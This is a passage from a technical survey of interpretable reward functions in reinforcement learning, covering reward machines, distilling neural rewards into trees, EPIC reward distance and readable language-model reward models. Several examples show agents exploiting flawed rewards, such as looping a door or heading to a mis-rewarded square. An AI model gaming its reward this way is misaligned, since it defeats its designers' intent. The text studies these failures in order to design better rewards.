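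The comments also show that the rules came from differences between the expert's data and the learner's. The expert's values on measurements 0 and 1 were typically negative, while the learner's were often positive. This makes causal confusion an obvious danger. In the usual version of Hopper, measurement 5 is forward speed, so the bonus for it makes sense. Measurement 0 is normally torso height, which shouldn't be negative unless somebody rescaled it. Without names and units, a reader can't tell whether penalising it is sensible.

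### Rewards that remember

All of these rewards depend only on the current state, so they can't handle tasks where what has already happened matters. For example, a robot might have to visit the left office, then the right office, and then return to its starting point.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) adds the missing memory. A reward machine has a small number of internal stages, and rules that determine which event moves it to the next stage and how much reward that earns. For the office task, it begins in stage 0. Reaching the left office earns 1 point and moves it to stage 1, reaching the right office earns 2 and moves it to stage 2, and returning earns 10. Reward machines can also express loops and conditions. The agent can learn faster by using the rules to work out, from one movement through the building, what would have happened in every stage.

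The reward values in a machine still have to be chosen carefully. If opening a door earns a point, an agent may open and close it forever. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) has a person draw the machine but leave the reward values blank, and a program fills them in from demonstrations. The person can add constraints, for example that the rewards for dropping a key and picking it up again add up to no more than zero, so that an agent can't gain reward by repeating the pair.

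Ten demonstrations were more than enough for the grid puzzles, and often one sufficed. On the two harder puzzles, the method failed without any constraints. Constraining only the sign of each reward was sufficient, and on one puzzle it led to faster learning than the full set of constraints, which had apparently ruled out some good reward values.

With an ordinary reward machine, someone must also write a program that detects events such as "the robot is in the left office". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* instead uses formulas over the raw measurements. For example, the robot is in the left office when 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where x and y are its coordinates.

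The method can learn both the formulas and the stages. It starts with a single-stage machine and trains an agent while comparing the machine's rewards with the environment's. When the two differ, it stores the trajectory as a counterexample. A logic solver then searches for a machine that reproduces every reward in every stored trajectory. It tries one stage first, then two, and so on, so the result has as few stages as possible. In the simpler version, the user supplies the possible conditions. In the other, the user supplies only a template, such as a range for each measurement, and the solver fills in the limits.

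On a grid of whole-number positions, this method recovered a machine equivalent to the true one, and the agents learned the best policy. With continuous positions, the machine was very close to the true one, and the agents did well but not perfectly. Agents without such a machine did worse, even when they could see the last 100 states.

This method needs the environment to supply the true reward at every step, so it can explain an existing numerical reward but can't infer one from human judgements. With noisy rewards, requiring an exact match would also force the solver to add stages or conditions to account for the noise.

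### When code stops being readable

Researchers disagree about what counts as interpretable code. Xie and colleagues describe their Python rewards as highly interpretable. Memery and Subr (2026) say in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* that Eureka's rewards, which are also free-form Python, are not interpretable. Sheikh and colleagues would not call a reward with 22 operations interpretable. Sapora and colleagues call all their rewards interpretable, including one of about 220 lines for setting a phone's timer.

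Length is part of the problem. Eureka and GRACE don't penalize it in their scores, and GRACE's instructions call for general, reusable code, which tends to be longer. Memery and Subr subtract a penalty of log(lines) / 5 from the score of each program they evolve. Going from 10 lines to 20 lowers the score by 0.14, and so does going from 100 to 200, so the penalty does little to keep an already long program from growing. The three-layer limit in LISR kept its formula short but didn't remove the operations that had no effect. Simplifying a program before anyone reads it would solve some of these problems.

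Long programs usually divide the work among helper functions, where faults can be hard to notice. The timer reward has a function that converts the user's request into seconds. If the request contains no digits, as in "half an hour", the function defaults to one minute without warning. Another function reads the time on the screen. If the screen shows "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds", the function takes the last two numbers and sets the hours to zero, so an agent asked for a five-minute timer would earn the full reward for setting this one. Both faults are obvious in the few lines that contain them, but a reader has to find those lines first. An advantage of code is that anyone can test a helper function on its own, for example by giving the first one twenty ways of asking for a timer.

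Helpers can also make a reward look simpler than it is. Memery and Subr have a language model write short goals in a small language with terms such as AND, NOT, AFTER and COUNT. Each goal refers to named events, and evolved Python programs detect the events. One goal for a simulated pool table is to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion. The resulting program has five conditions:

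- The cue ball curves around the black ball.
- It then hits the 9-ball.
- No ball touches a cushion.
- The 9-ball goes into the right pocket.
- The cue ball stops near a chosen point.

The score is roughly the share of conditions that a shot meets, with partial credit for the last. A straight shot that pots the ball cleanly fails the first two conditions and scores at most 0.6. A curving shot that meets every condition except potting the ball scores higher, at 0.8. A reader can find this problem by reading five short conditions, without any Python. Across ten goals and 100 table layouts, partial credit still worked better on average than a plain yes or no.

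A reader who checks only the conditions has to trust that the detectors work. Some rejected detectors had arbitrary thresholds, such as a cue-ball speed of 0.2, and gave nearly the same output for every shot. A few detectors with fixed thresholds scored well anyway, and Memery and Subr warn that a high score doesn't guarantee a sound detector.

Unexplained constants are a problem in short programs too. In the office task with continuous positions, the solver set one edge of the left office at 4.99994980 instead of 5. Any number that fits between the recorded positions would have worked, so the extra digits are meaningless. A person can easily check this by rounding the number to 5 and running the machine on the stored trajectories. If it still reproduces every recorded reward, 5 fits the data equally well. The weights in the Hopper reward are harder to check, because changing a 3 to a 2 may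 alter what the agent does, and finding out requires training another agent.

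## Distilling a neural reward into a tree or formula

Many teams already have a neural reward, fitted to comparisons that took people hours to give. Instead of starting again with a readable form, they could distil the network, which means fitting a tree or formula that imitates it. Distillation has four steps:

1. Collect a large set of states, or of steps from one state to the next if the reward depends on both.
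2. Run the neural reward on each of them and record the output.
3. Fit a small tree or formula that predicts these outputs from named features.
4. Measure how well the surrogate and the network agree on examples held back from the fitting.

Distilling a neural reward is easier than growing a reward tree from comparisons. The network scores every step, so nobody has to guess which steps of a good trajectory deserve credit, and it can label as many states as the designer wants.

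Very little research has tried distilling rewards. Kalra and Brown proposed distilling neural rewards with known faults into their soft trees, but left this to future work. Russell and Santos (2019) fit decision trees to reward functions. According to *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), Russell and Santos ranked the features by their importance across all states and again in individual states, and trusted the explanation if the two rankings were similar. Similar rankings don't show that the tree and the reward agree in states missing from the data. Michaud and colleagues studied networks directly because a reward may have failure modes that a simplified model doesn't capture. No published experiment appears to have trained agents on both a neural reward and its distilled copy, so most of the evidence below comes from distilled policies.

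### A surrogate that is 99% right

Suppose a robot starts on square 50 in a row of 100 squares and should go to square 60 and stay there. The neural reward gives 1 for each step on square 60 and 0 on every other square except square 1, where an error makes it give 5. Someone distils it into a one-line rule, "1 on square 60, otherwise 0". The rule agrees with the network on 99 of the 100 squares, and a reader would find nothing wrong with it.

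With γ = 0.99, going to square 60 and staying there has a return of about 90 under the network. Going to square 1 takes 49 steps but has a return of about 306, so a well-trained agent goes to square 1. Inspecting the surrogate wouldn't reveal this, and neither would training a second agent on it, because that agent would go to square 60.

Part of the problem is that counting agreements gives an error of 5 the same weight as an error of 0.1. The correlation between the surrogate and the network over the 100 squares is only 0.19, which is low enough to reveal the error. But the correlation reveals it only if the data include square 1. A robot that steps left or right at random for 200 steps reaches square 1 in about one run in 2,000, so on recordings of random behaviour the surrogate would look almost perfect by either measure.

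### Choosing the states and the features

The states in the network's training data are the easiest to get but the least likely to reveal a fault, because the network was fitted to them. Random states cover more of the state space, but for a robot with dozens of measurements, most random combinations are physically impossible, and a small tree may use up its few splits on them. The most informative states are those that an agent reaches after training on the network's reward, but reading the reward was supposed to avoid the need for that training. A short training run, or a search of the simulator for states with unusually high scores, would be a compromise that takes less compute.

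Researchers who distil policies face a similar problem, because a tree's small mistakes lead it into states that the original policy never visits. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger, an algorithm that repeatedly adds states from both the original policy and the tree to the training data. For a reward, the equivalent would be to train one agent on the network and another on the surrogate, label the states that either agent reaches, and fit the surrogate again.

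The choice of features matters as much as the choice of states. Michaud and colleagues trained a neural reward on images of a small grid, with the goal in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal. They found that the network had instead learned to give 1 when no goal is visible and 0 when one is. The two rules agree on the recorded images because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. A surrogate with the feature "agent is on the goal" could match the network on every recorded image and still misdescribe the rule the network learned.

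Editing the images showed that the network gives a high output when it sees no goal. Removing the goal brought the output close to 1, and when a second goal was added, the output stayed close to 0 even as the agent reached one of them. An agent trained on this network still did well, including in a version of the grid with two goals. But if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, the network would reward the agent for going to it.

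In the Atari game Seaquest, another of their networks relied mainly on the score display. A designer who listed the positions of the submarine and its enemies as features, but not the score, would get a surrogate that omits the main information the network used.

### Rewards that look different but mean the same

The network may also contain potential shaping, which makes step-by-step agreement a poor test of a surrogate. In the next example, a robot is either in a hall or at a goal, and γ = 0.5. Surrogate A is a simple rule that gives 1 if the step ends at the goal. Surrogate B copies the network except that it gives 0 for staying at the goal.

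| Step | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Network and A without shaping | B without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Hall to goal | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Goal to hall | 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 1.375 |
| Goal to goal | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.375 |

The best policy under the network's reward is to go to the goal and stay, even though the network seems to punish reaching the goal and reward leaving it. Staying forever has a return of 6, while repeatedly leaving and coming back has a return of 4.67. Surrogate A has the same best policy, although it matches the network on only one step in four. Surrogate B matches on three steps in four, but an agent trained on it would walk in and out of the goal forever.

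Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that ignores shaping. It starts by converting each reward r to a standard form:

C(s → s′) = r(s → s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for steps that start in s, with the next state drawn at random from a chosen set, and M is the average of m over all states. If the reward depends on the action, the averages also cover actions. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers every reward for leaving s by 1. It also lowers m(s) by 1, apart from a constant that the last term removes, so subtracting m(s) undoes the change. The γm(s′) term likewise undoes the change in rewards for entering a state.

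For the network in the table, m is −0.5 for the hall and 3.5 for the goal, and M is 1.5. The reward for the step from hall to goal becomes −1 + 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5. Surrogate A gives exactly the same standard form.

The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance. Surrogate A has a correlation of 1 with the network and a distance of 0, while surrogate B has a correlation of −0.64 and a distance of 0.91.

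A simpler alternative is to compare the returns of whole trajectories, since shaping mostly cancels when the rewards are summed. Shaping does not cancel completely if the trajectories start in different states. On a task where a point moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues found that this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave a distance below 0.001.

Jenner and Gleave note that EPIC can't show whether a learned reward is correct unless the true reward is available. In distillation, the designer can still use EPIC to compare the surrogate with the network, because both are available. A small distance would show only that the surrogate is a good copy of the network, which may itself be wrong.

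Shaping also affects how large the surrogate has to be. A tree needs four leaves to reproduce the network in the table but only two to express surrogate A, so it makes sense to remove as much shaping as possible with Jenner and Gleave's method before fitting the tree.

### EPIC still depends on the states

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make their own measure fail. In a maze where the agent has to go around a wall, Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The table compares Mirage with two learned rewards, using steps recorded from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of both. An agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

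| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward, random steps | Expert steps | Mixed steps | True return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than both learned rewards on random steps or expert steps, but it produced the worst agent. A mixture of the two revealed the flaw because the expert actions took the agent around the wall and the random actions then moved it away from the goal. This real experiment shows the same problem as the 100-square example, except that it compares the flawed reward with the true one rather than with a surrogate.

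Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong one of two rewards. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance and to a number K, which reflects how much more often the trained agents take a given step than it occurs in the data. If one recorded step in 100,000 is on square 1 and the agent ends up there permanently, K is at least 100,000, and the limit is far too high to be useful.

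Another weakness is that EPIC pairs every state with every other, including pairs that no real step connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural reward's output for such a step is arbitrary, because nothing like it was in the training data. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. In two simulated tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents significantly better than EPIC. However, it needs that model, and its results may not hold if the environment changes. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. This is because most of what the two rewards share may have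 no effect on behaviour.

### What distilled policies suggest

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the policies of five simulated drones, which search a grid for targets and exchange messages, into decision trees. With a depth of 15 and about 1,800 tests per drone, the trees chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of held-out cases. Agreement was 91.2% at depth 10 and 98.3% at depth 20, which took about 4,200 tests. The choice of features affected agreement more than depth did, since trees of depth 15 that used only the raw observations agreed with the network 78.2% of the time.

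A tree with 1,800 tests is too large for a person to read. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that software check the whole tree and that people read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. A reader of a distilled reward could similarly begin with the paths to its highest-scoring leaves, because training will steer the agent toward them.

Even 97.9% agreement guarantees little. If every disagreement caused a collision, the networks' collision probability could exceed the trees' by 0.021 for each of the 200 steps in a run. This adds up to 4.2, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also ran the original policies. The collision rates were close, at 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks, partly because only 7% of the disagreements were in states close to a collision. The trees were less accurate about success, predicting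 that the drones would find all the targets in 43.8% of runs, compared with 48.2% for the networks.

A distilled policy that matches the original's actions more often can still earn a lower return. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled a LunarLander policy into a tree that chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the original's return. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action, agreed in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the return. The original agent was weak, so imitating it less closely may have helped. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) fits the tree to maximise return instead of matching actions, and reports gains in performance and consistency with the original. For reward distillation, this suggests giving more weight to errors that would change the best policy.

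Average return can also hide rare failures. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, fitted formulas to neural controllers for two pole-swinging tasks, using states saved during training. After further tuning, the formulas' average returns were comparable to the networks'. But the formulas had significantly more starting points from which they failed for a very long time, and Cyranka and colleagues proved mathematically that such failures exist. A distilled reward could likewise match the network on average and still be badly wrong in more states.

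Some evidence also suggests that short formulas lose something important. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) distilled learned training algorithms, rather than rewards, into formulas. The formula with the closest fit consistently did better than the one that balanced fit against length. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures this trade-off for policies by removing parts of a tree one step at a time and testing performance after each removal. A designer could do the same for a distilled reward, recording its EPIC distance from the network at each size.

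These results may overstate how large a tree or formula needs to be. Michaud and colleagues argue that an objective is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a driver's turns may be hard to predict even when the driver is clearly going to the airport. The 17-leaf tree for the aircraft-chasing task in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* supports this, since its rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the true reward. However, a learned reward network is usually messier than the true reward. A small surrogate would smooth out noise like that left in Jenner and Gleave's plots, and an agent may learn to exploit some of that noise.

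However, the results probably overstate fidelity. A wrong action in a distilled policy matters only if the agent happens to reach that state, but training an agent on a distilled reward steers it towards the reward's errors.

### Whether to train on the surrogate itself

If the agent trains on the surrogate, the reader can see exactly what it is rewarded for. Rudin's objection that a surrogate misdescribes the original does not apply, because the original is no longer used. The designer can also correct a bad rule before training. In the 100-square example, the simplification happens to remove the network's error, and the agent goes to the right square.

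The same simplification can remove something the network got right. Suppose the rare region were a stairwell where the network correctly gave −5. A surrogate that omitted it could still agree with the network 99% of the time, but the agent would have no reason to avoid the stairs. The surrogate also inherits any causal confusion that is common in the data and adds errors of its own. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* leaves the network in place and explains it afterwards, on the grounds that readable forms can reduce performance.

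Designers should at least test the surrogate on the original human comparisons, not only against the network. If the surrogate predicts held-out choices as well as the network does, those choices provide no evidence for the detail the surrogate dropped. Designers should also compare the surrogate with a tree grown directly from the same comparisons. Distillation would be worth the extra stage if the network's step-by-step labels led to a better tree of the same size, but nobody seems to have tested this.

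If the agent trains on the network instead, the surrogate is still useful for finding faults. A reader who notices a suspicious rule can run the network on a few states where the rule applies to check whether the network has the same fault. If no rule looks suspicious, the reader has no equivalent check, because the surrogate doesn't show which states to try.

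## Measuring what readability costs in accuracy

People who keep a neural reward usually do so because they expect a readable one to be less accurate. How much less depends partly on how we measure accuracy. We can count how many preference comparisons the reward model predicts correctly, or calculate the correlation between its rewards and the true rewards. We can also train an agent on it and see how much true return the agent loses. Bewley and colleagues express that loss as a regret ratio:

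regret ratio = (G_true − G_learned) / (G_true − G_random)

All three terms are returns under the true reward. G_true comes from an agent that uses the true reward, G_learned from one that uses the reward model, and G_random from a random policy. A ratio of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent does no better than random.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose a drone has four possible routes with true returns of 10, 9, 5 and 0, so a random choice earns 6 on average. For simplicity, the correlations in the table are calculated over whole routes rather than single steps.

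| Error in the reward model | Scores for the four routes | Comparisons predicted | Correlation | Route chosen | Regret ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two best routes | 9, 10, 5, 0 | 5 of 6 | 0.98 | Second | 0.25 |
| Reverses the three worst routes | 10, 0, 5, 9 | 3 of 6 | −0.31 | First | 0 |
| Puts the worst route on top | 9, 5, 0, 10 | 3 of 6 | −0.15 | Fourth | 2.5 |
| Exaggerates the best route | 100, 3, 2, 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.60 | First | 0 |

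The agent's return depends only on the top-scoring route, whereas the other two measures count every route. Two of these reward models predict half the comparisons correctly, but one doesn't lower the agent's return and the other makes the agent perform far worse than random. Errors in the rewards for single steps that cancel out over a recorded trajectory also may not cancel once an agent starts seeking out steps whose rewards are too high.

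With real people, only the first measure is available, because the other two need the true reward.

### Three flying tasks

Bewley and colleagues compared reward trees with neural rewards on three tasks for a simulated jet. The jet moves relative to a second aircraft or to an ideal landing position. The state consists of 37 numbers, and the agent sets pitch, roll, yaw and thrust about once a second. Aerospace engineers advised the researchers on choosing 30 features, such as distance, roll and g-force, to cover all three tasks.

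| Task | Aim | True reward is minus the sum of these penalties | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Turn round and fly alongside an aircraft on a straight path | Distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × difference in upward direction | 3 |
| Chase | Stay near an aircraft that turns at random | Gap between distance and 20 + 10 × angle away from line of sight + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50 | 4 |
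| Land | Approach a runway safely | Eleven weighted quantities, such as altitude and g-force, and four fixed penalties, such as 10 for touching the ground too early | 13 |

Bewley and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. In each run, the agent flew 200 trajectories, and an error-free oracle compared 1,000 pairs of them. The program updated the reward model after every flight. The neural reward model had three layers of 256 units, or about 140,000 parameters, while a tree with 20 leaves has 19 tests and 20 reward values.

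The agent chose each action by trying 20 sequences of ten actions in a learned model of the jet's movement, keeping the best five, and searching again near those, for ten rounds in all. It then carried out the first action of the resulting plan and started over.

### What the trees cost

The table shows the median regret ratio over the ten runs, with the best run in brackets. "Error tree" means a tree grown by counting wrongly predicted comparisons, and "variance tree" means one grown by the original method.

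| Task | Neural reward | Error tree | Variance tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

Compared with the network, the error tree cost 12 percentage points of regret on Follow, 7 on Chase and about 4 on Land.

The network's ratio on Chase is negative because agents using its learned reward earned slightly more true reward than agents using the true reward directly. Using the true reward therefore does not set an upper limit on performance in these experiments. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped. This is plausible because the planner looks only ten steps ahead and can benefit from a reward that gives early credit for moves that help later.

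The best error tree on Land did slightly better than the typical network. But a designer working with real people couldn't train ten trees and pick the best by regret, because measuring regret requires the true reward. The designer would have to choose by reading the trees and watching the agents, and watching may not reveal much. On Follow, the flights from the best error tree were almost indistinguishable from those of the best network, even though their regret ratios differed.

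The ranking may also depend on the training algorithm. Bewley and colleagues repeated Follow with soft actor-critic, which learns a policy instead of planning. It needed about 50,000 flights to do as well as the planner did with 200. The variance tree appeared to do best of the three reward models when training was short and worst when it was long. They had time to try this on only one task, but the result suggests that a ranking measured after brief training may change with more training.

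### Better predictions without better agents

On Follow and Land, the error trees predicted more comparisons correctly than the networks, but the trees' agents still lost more return. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing preferences and producing a good policy are different problems.

The trees' lead is also weaker than it looks, because it was measured on the same comparisons used to fit the reward models. Tree growth directly minimises the number of wrong predictions, while the network minimises the Bradley-Terry penalty. The result therefore shows that trees fit their own data well by the measure they were built to minimise, but not that they would predict new comparisons better.

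For a fairer test, Bewley and colleagues generated 200 separate flights for each task. They used the true reward but randomly varied how much the planner searched, so the flights ranged from nearly optimal to barely better than random. They checked how well each reward model's step rewards correlated with the true ones, and how well it ranked whole flights. The networks were sometimes slightly better than the error trees and sometimes no better. Reward models whose rankings were further from the true ranking tended to produce worse agents, but there were exceptions.

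### Fewer comparisons and more mistakes

People provide fewer and less reliable comparisons than an oracle does. Bewley and colleagues therefore varied the number of comparisons, the number of trajectories, and the oracle's error rate. They also tried an oracle that gave less weight to the early part of a flight, as a forgetful person might. They ran each variation five times.

Cutting either the comparisons or the trajectories to a quarter caused no major drop in performance, and adding more brought little improvement. The oracle could answer about 20% of questions wrongly before performance fell significantly. Networks remained better in most cases, but the gap usually narrowed as conditions got harder, except that the trees didn't catch up at ranking flights when the oracle made mistakes.

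These results are encouraging, but the simulated mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so most involved pairs that were nearly equal. People can also make consistent errors, such as repeatedly failing to mark down collisions. The earlier survey of 62 people didn't include a neural reward, so it can't show whether a network would handle such errors better than a tree.

### What the best Chase tree learned

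The 17-leaf tree described earlier had the lowest regret ratio of the ten error trees on Chase, at −0.011. It uses all four features in the true reward, in broadly the right directions. Its altitude rule worked well, since the agent flew below 50 in only 8 of 500 flights.

The tree's altitude rule may not cover every case, however. One leaf contains mostly ordinary states but also a few with large penalties under the true reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest splitting this leaf again, perhaps by altitude. If altitude explains the penalties, the tree applies its altitude rule on some branches but not on this one. A reader who saw "altitude below 50" near the top of the tree might not think to check whether the rule applies on every branch.

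The tree also lowers the reward when the two aircraft are moving apart, although closing speed isn't part of the true reward for Chase. Bewley and colleagues call this a sign of causal confusion but think it may help the agent by acting as reward shaping. A penalty proportional to the change in distance would cancel out when the jet moves away and comes back, but a yes/no test on closing speed doesn't cancel this way. A jet that moves away quickly in one step and returns slowly over ten gets one low reward and ten high ones, so the rule could reward repeatedly moving away and returning. The agent showed no sign of doing this, and the negative regret ratio suggests that the rule was harmless or useful here.

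The measures give conflicting results for this tree too. Its step rewards don't fully match the true ones, but an agent using it did slightly better than one using the true reward.

### Does the gap close as the true reward becomes less linear?

The true reward in Follow is a weighted sum, while those in the other two tasks have more terms and sudden jumps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between networks and trees shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear, but say this needs further experiments.

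This is to be expected because a tree has to approximate a slope with flat steps, and moving within a step doesn't change the reward. Follow has three sloping features, so a regular grid with three levels of each would take 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 leaves, more than the typical tree had. A sudden drop needs only one test.

The data only weakly support this argument. With three tasks, the gaps would fall in the predicted order one time in six by chance. Between Chase and Land, the error tree's regret rose slightly, from 0.040 to 0.050, and the gap narrowed only because the network's regret rose more, from −0.030 to 0.014. It also isn't clear that Land is less linear than Chase, because 11 of Land's 15 penalties are slopes.

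The regret ratio is also hard to compare across tasks, because it divides each loss by the gap between random flying and the best agent. Losing 10 points gives a ratio of 0.10 if that gap is 100 points, but 0.03 if it is 300. Some of the difference between tasks could therefore come from how badly random flying does at each one. A better test would keep a single task and replace the slopes in its true reward with jumps, one at a time.

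Follow also shows that using a tree can lose more accuracy than readability requires. All three features in Follow's true reward were on the list of 30, so a linear reward, which is also readable, could have reproduced it exactly, but Bewley and colleagues didn't test one. The tree's regret of 0.120 is probably best attributed to choosing the wrong readable form.

### Is there a trade-off at all?

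Rudin argues that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without evidence. When data come as meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Rudin adds that readability helps people find a model's faults and then improve the data or the features, and that comparing models on a fixed dataset misses this, one of readability's main benefits.

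The Chase tree illustrates this second point, because a reader can see that it has no test near the ideal distance of 20 and ask for comparisons that would add one. The aircraft experiments didn't include this step, so they measure the accuracy lost by using a tree that nobody has read and corrected.

The main reply to Rudin is that the requirement for meaningful features is hard to meet. In the aircraft study, the feature list contained everything the true reward needed, but nobody can guarantee this when the reward exists only in a pilot's head. The loss in performance was far larger on Atari images, where Kalra and Brown's best trees reached 60% and 37% of the neural reward's score. GRACE's code, which mostly used named measurements, often matched neural rewards. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the features, although these studies also differ in many other ways.

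The aircraft comparison may understate how much accuracy is lost by relying on named features. The network received the same 30 features as the trees, so the study can't show what the network might have learned from the raw state. If a pilot cared about something missing from the list, both kinds of reward model would have missed it, and the accuracy gap between them could have stayed small.

Readability can reduce training speed as well as accuracy. Training was much slower with MacGlashan and colleagues' most reliable method for splitting values into labelled components.

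A simpler reward can be more accurate. Bewley and colleagues cite Tien and colleagues' finding that larger reward models carry a higher risk of causal confusion. A network can use any feature that slightly improves its fit, whereas the size penalty on a tree keeps out a feature that by coincidence explains two or three comparisons in 1,000.

But limiting the size doesn't remove coincidences that hold across most of the data. In the spoon-feeding task, a linear reward could have used the signed distance to the mouth just as easily as the network did. The Chase tree also included the closing-speed test despite the penalty.

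Simple rewards may also give an agent too little feedback. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021), which Bewley and colleagues mention, addresses this by searching for rewards that are zero almost everywhere but still speed up learning and preserve the desired behaviour.

A simple potential can help an agent learn while keeping the reward easy to read. In a building with two rooms where only the goal in the far room gives a reward, an agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Potential shaping based on distance to the goal would help, but it changes the reward for nearly every movement. If the potential is instead 0 in the first room and 1 in the second, with γ = 1, going through the door earns 1 point, going back loses it, and every other movement keeps its original reward. The best policy doesn't change as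 long as the potential returns to zero at the end of the run. The agent gets a useful signal halfway, and the reader has only two extra numbers to check.

This kind of design requires knowing which behaviour is desirable, so it doesn't solve the problem of learning a reward from people. It does show that a short reward can still guide the agent's search.

### Readable reward models for language models

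Language-model researchers usually measure accuracy by how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. The features they use are mostly patterns in a network's internal activity, which someone has to name afterwards.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, replace the upper half of a language model with a weighted sum of features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the largest version, the list has about 65,000 features, of which 192 are active for each answer. Another language model describes each feature from text that activates it. One feature that responds to calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one that responds to harmful advice has a negative weight.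 Increasing the influence of one safety feature raised the scores of safe answers and left other scores almost unchanged.

This reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while the best other model scored 72.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that readability did not reduce quality. However, their two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below every other model in the comparison. The other models' scores came from a public leaderboard, and those models differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of readability. The model's sum is also too long for a person to follow, even for a single answer.

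Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tested the same method on different data. The method predicted 75.7% of preferences correctly, compared with 83.5% for a plain reward model. The plain model started from a language model that had already been trained as a reward model, which may explain some of the difference.

Wang and colleagues' own method combines several scorers, called experts, with a router that decides how much weight each expert gets for a given question. In ordinary training, the experts end up nearly alike. To prevent this, they add penalties that push the router to use few experts per question but all of them overall, and that keep the experts' judgements distinct. The experts then specialise in recognisable areas, such as cooking questions or competition mathematics. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each kind of reward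 model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | Answers on Reddit | Mixed collection of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 70.7 | 83.5 |
| Ordinary experts | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Specialised experts | 70.2 | 83.8 |

Specialised experts were 2.7 points less accurate than ordinary experts on one dataset and 1.0 point less accurate on the other. They were almost exactly as accurate as a single scorer. On the Reddit data, much of the drop relative to ordinary experts seems to come from the router, which often failed to give the most weight to the expert that was best at a question.

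The argument that readability can also improve accuracy rests on how well models adapted to new preferences. For each of seven new preferences, such as a liking for humour or scientific rigour, Wang and colleagues adjusted only the router, using 50 examples. Across the seven, accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% with specialised experts and by 9.6 points to 53.5% with ordinary experts. The size of this advantage depends on the training data, though. When the experts were trained on another preference dataset, both kinds ended at about 79%.

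Named features can also improve a reward model that remains opaque. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave neural scorers four extra inputs: the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how closely it matched the question. Performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This supports the view that good features matter at least as much as the type of model.

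Training penalties can make reward components more distinct with only a small loss of accuracy, which is the most useful finding for control. A robot with distinct reward components might be easier to adapt to a new owner, because changing a few weights could match the owner's preferences.

The accuracy figures are harder to apply to control. Each of Wang and colleagues' experts still depends on a large neural network, whereas a control engineer can often build a fully readable reward from measurements with names and units. The scores also measure only how well the models predict preferences, so an engineer can't infer from a loss of one or two points how much return a robot would lose.

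## Training an agent hard against a readable reward

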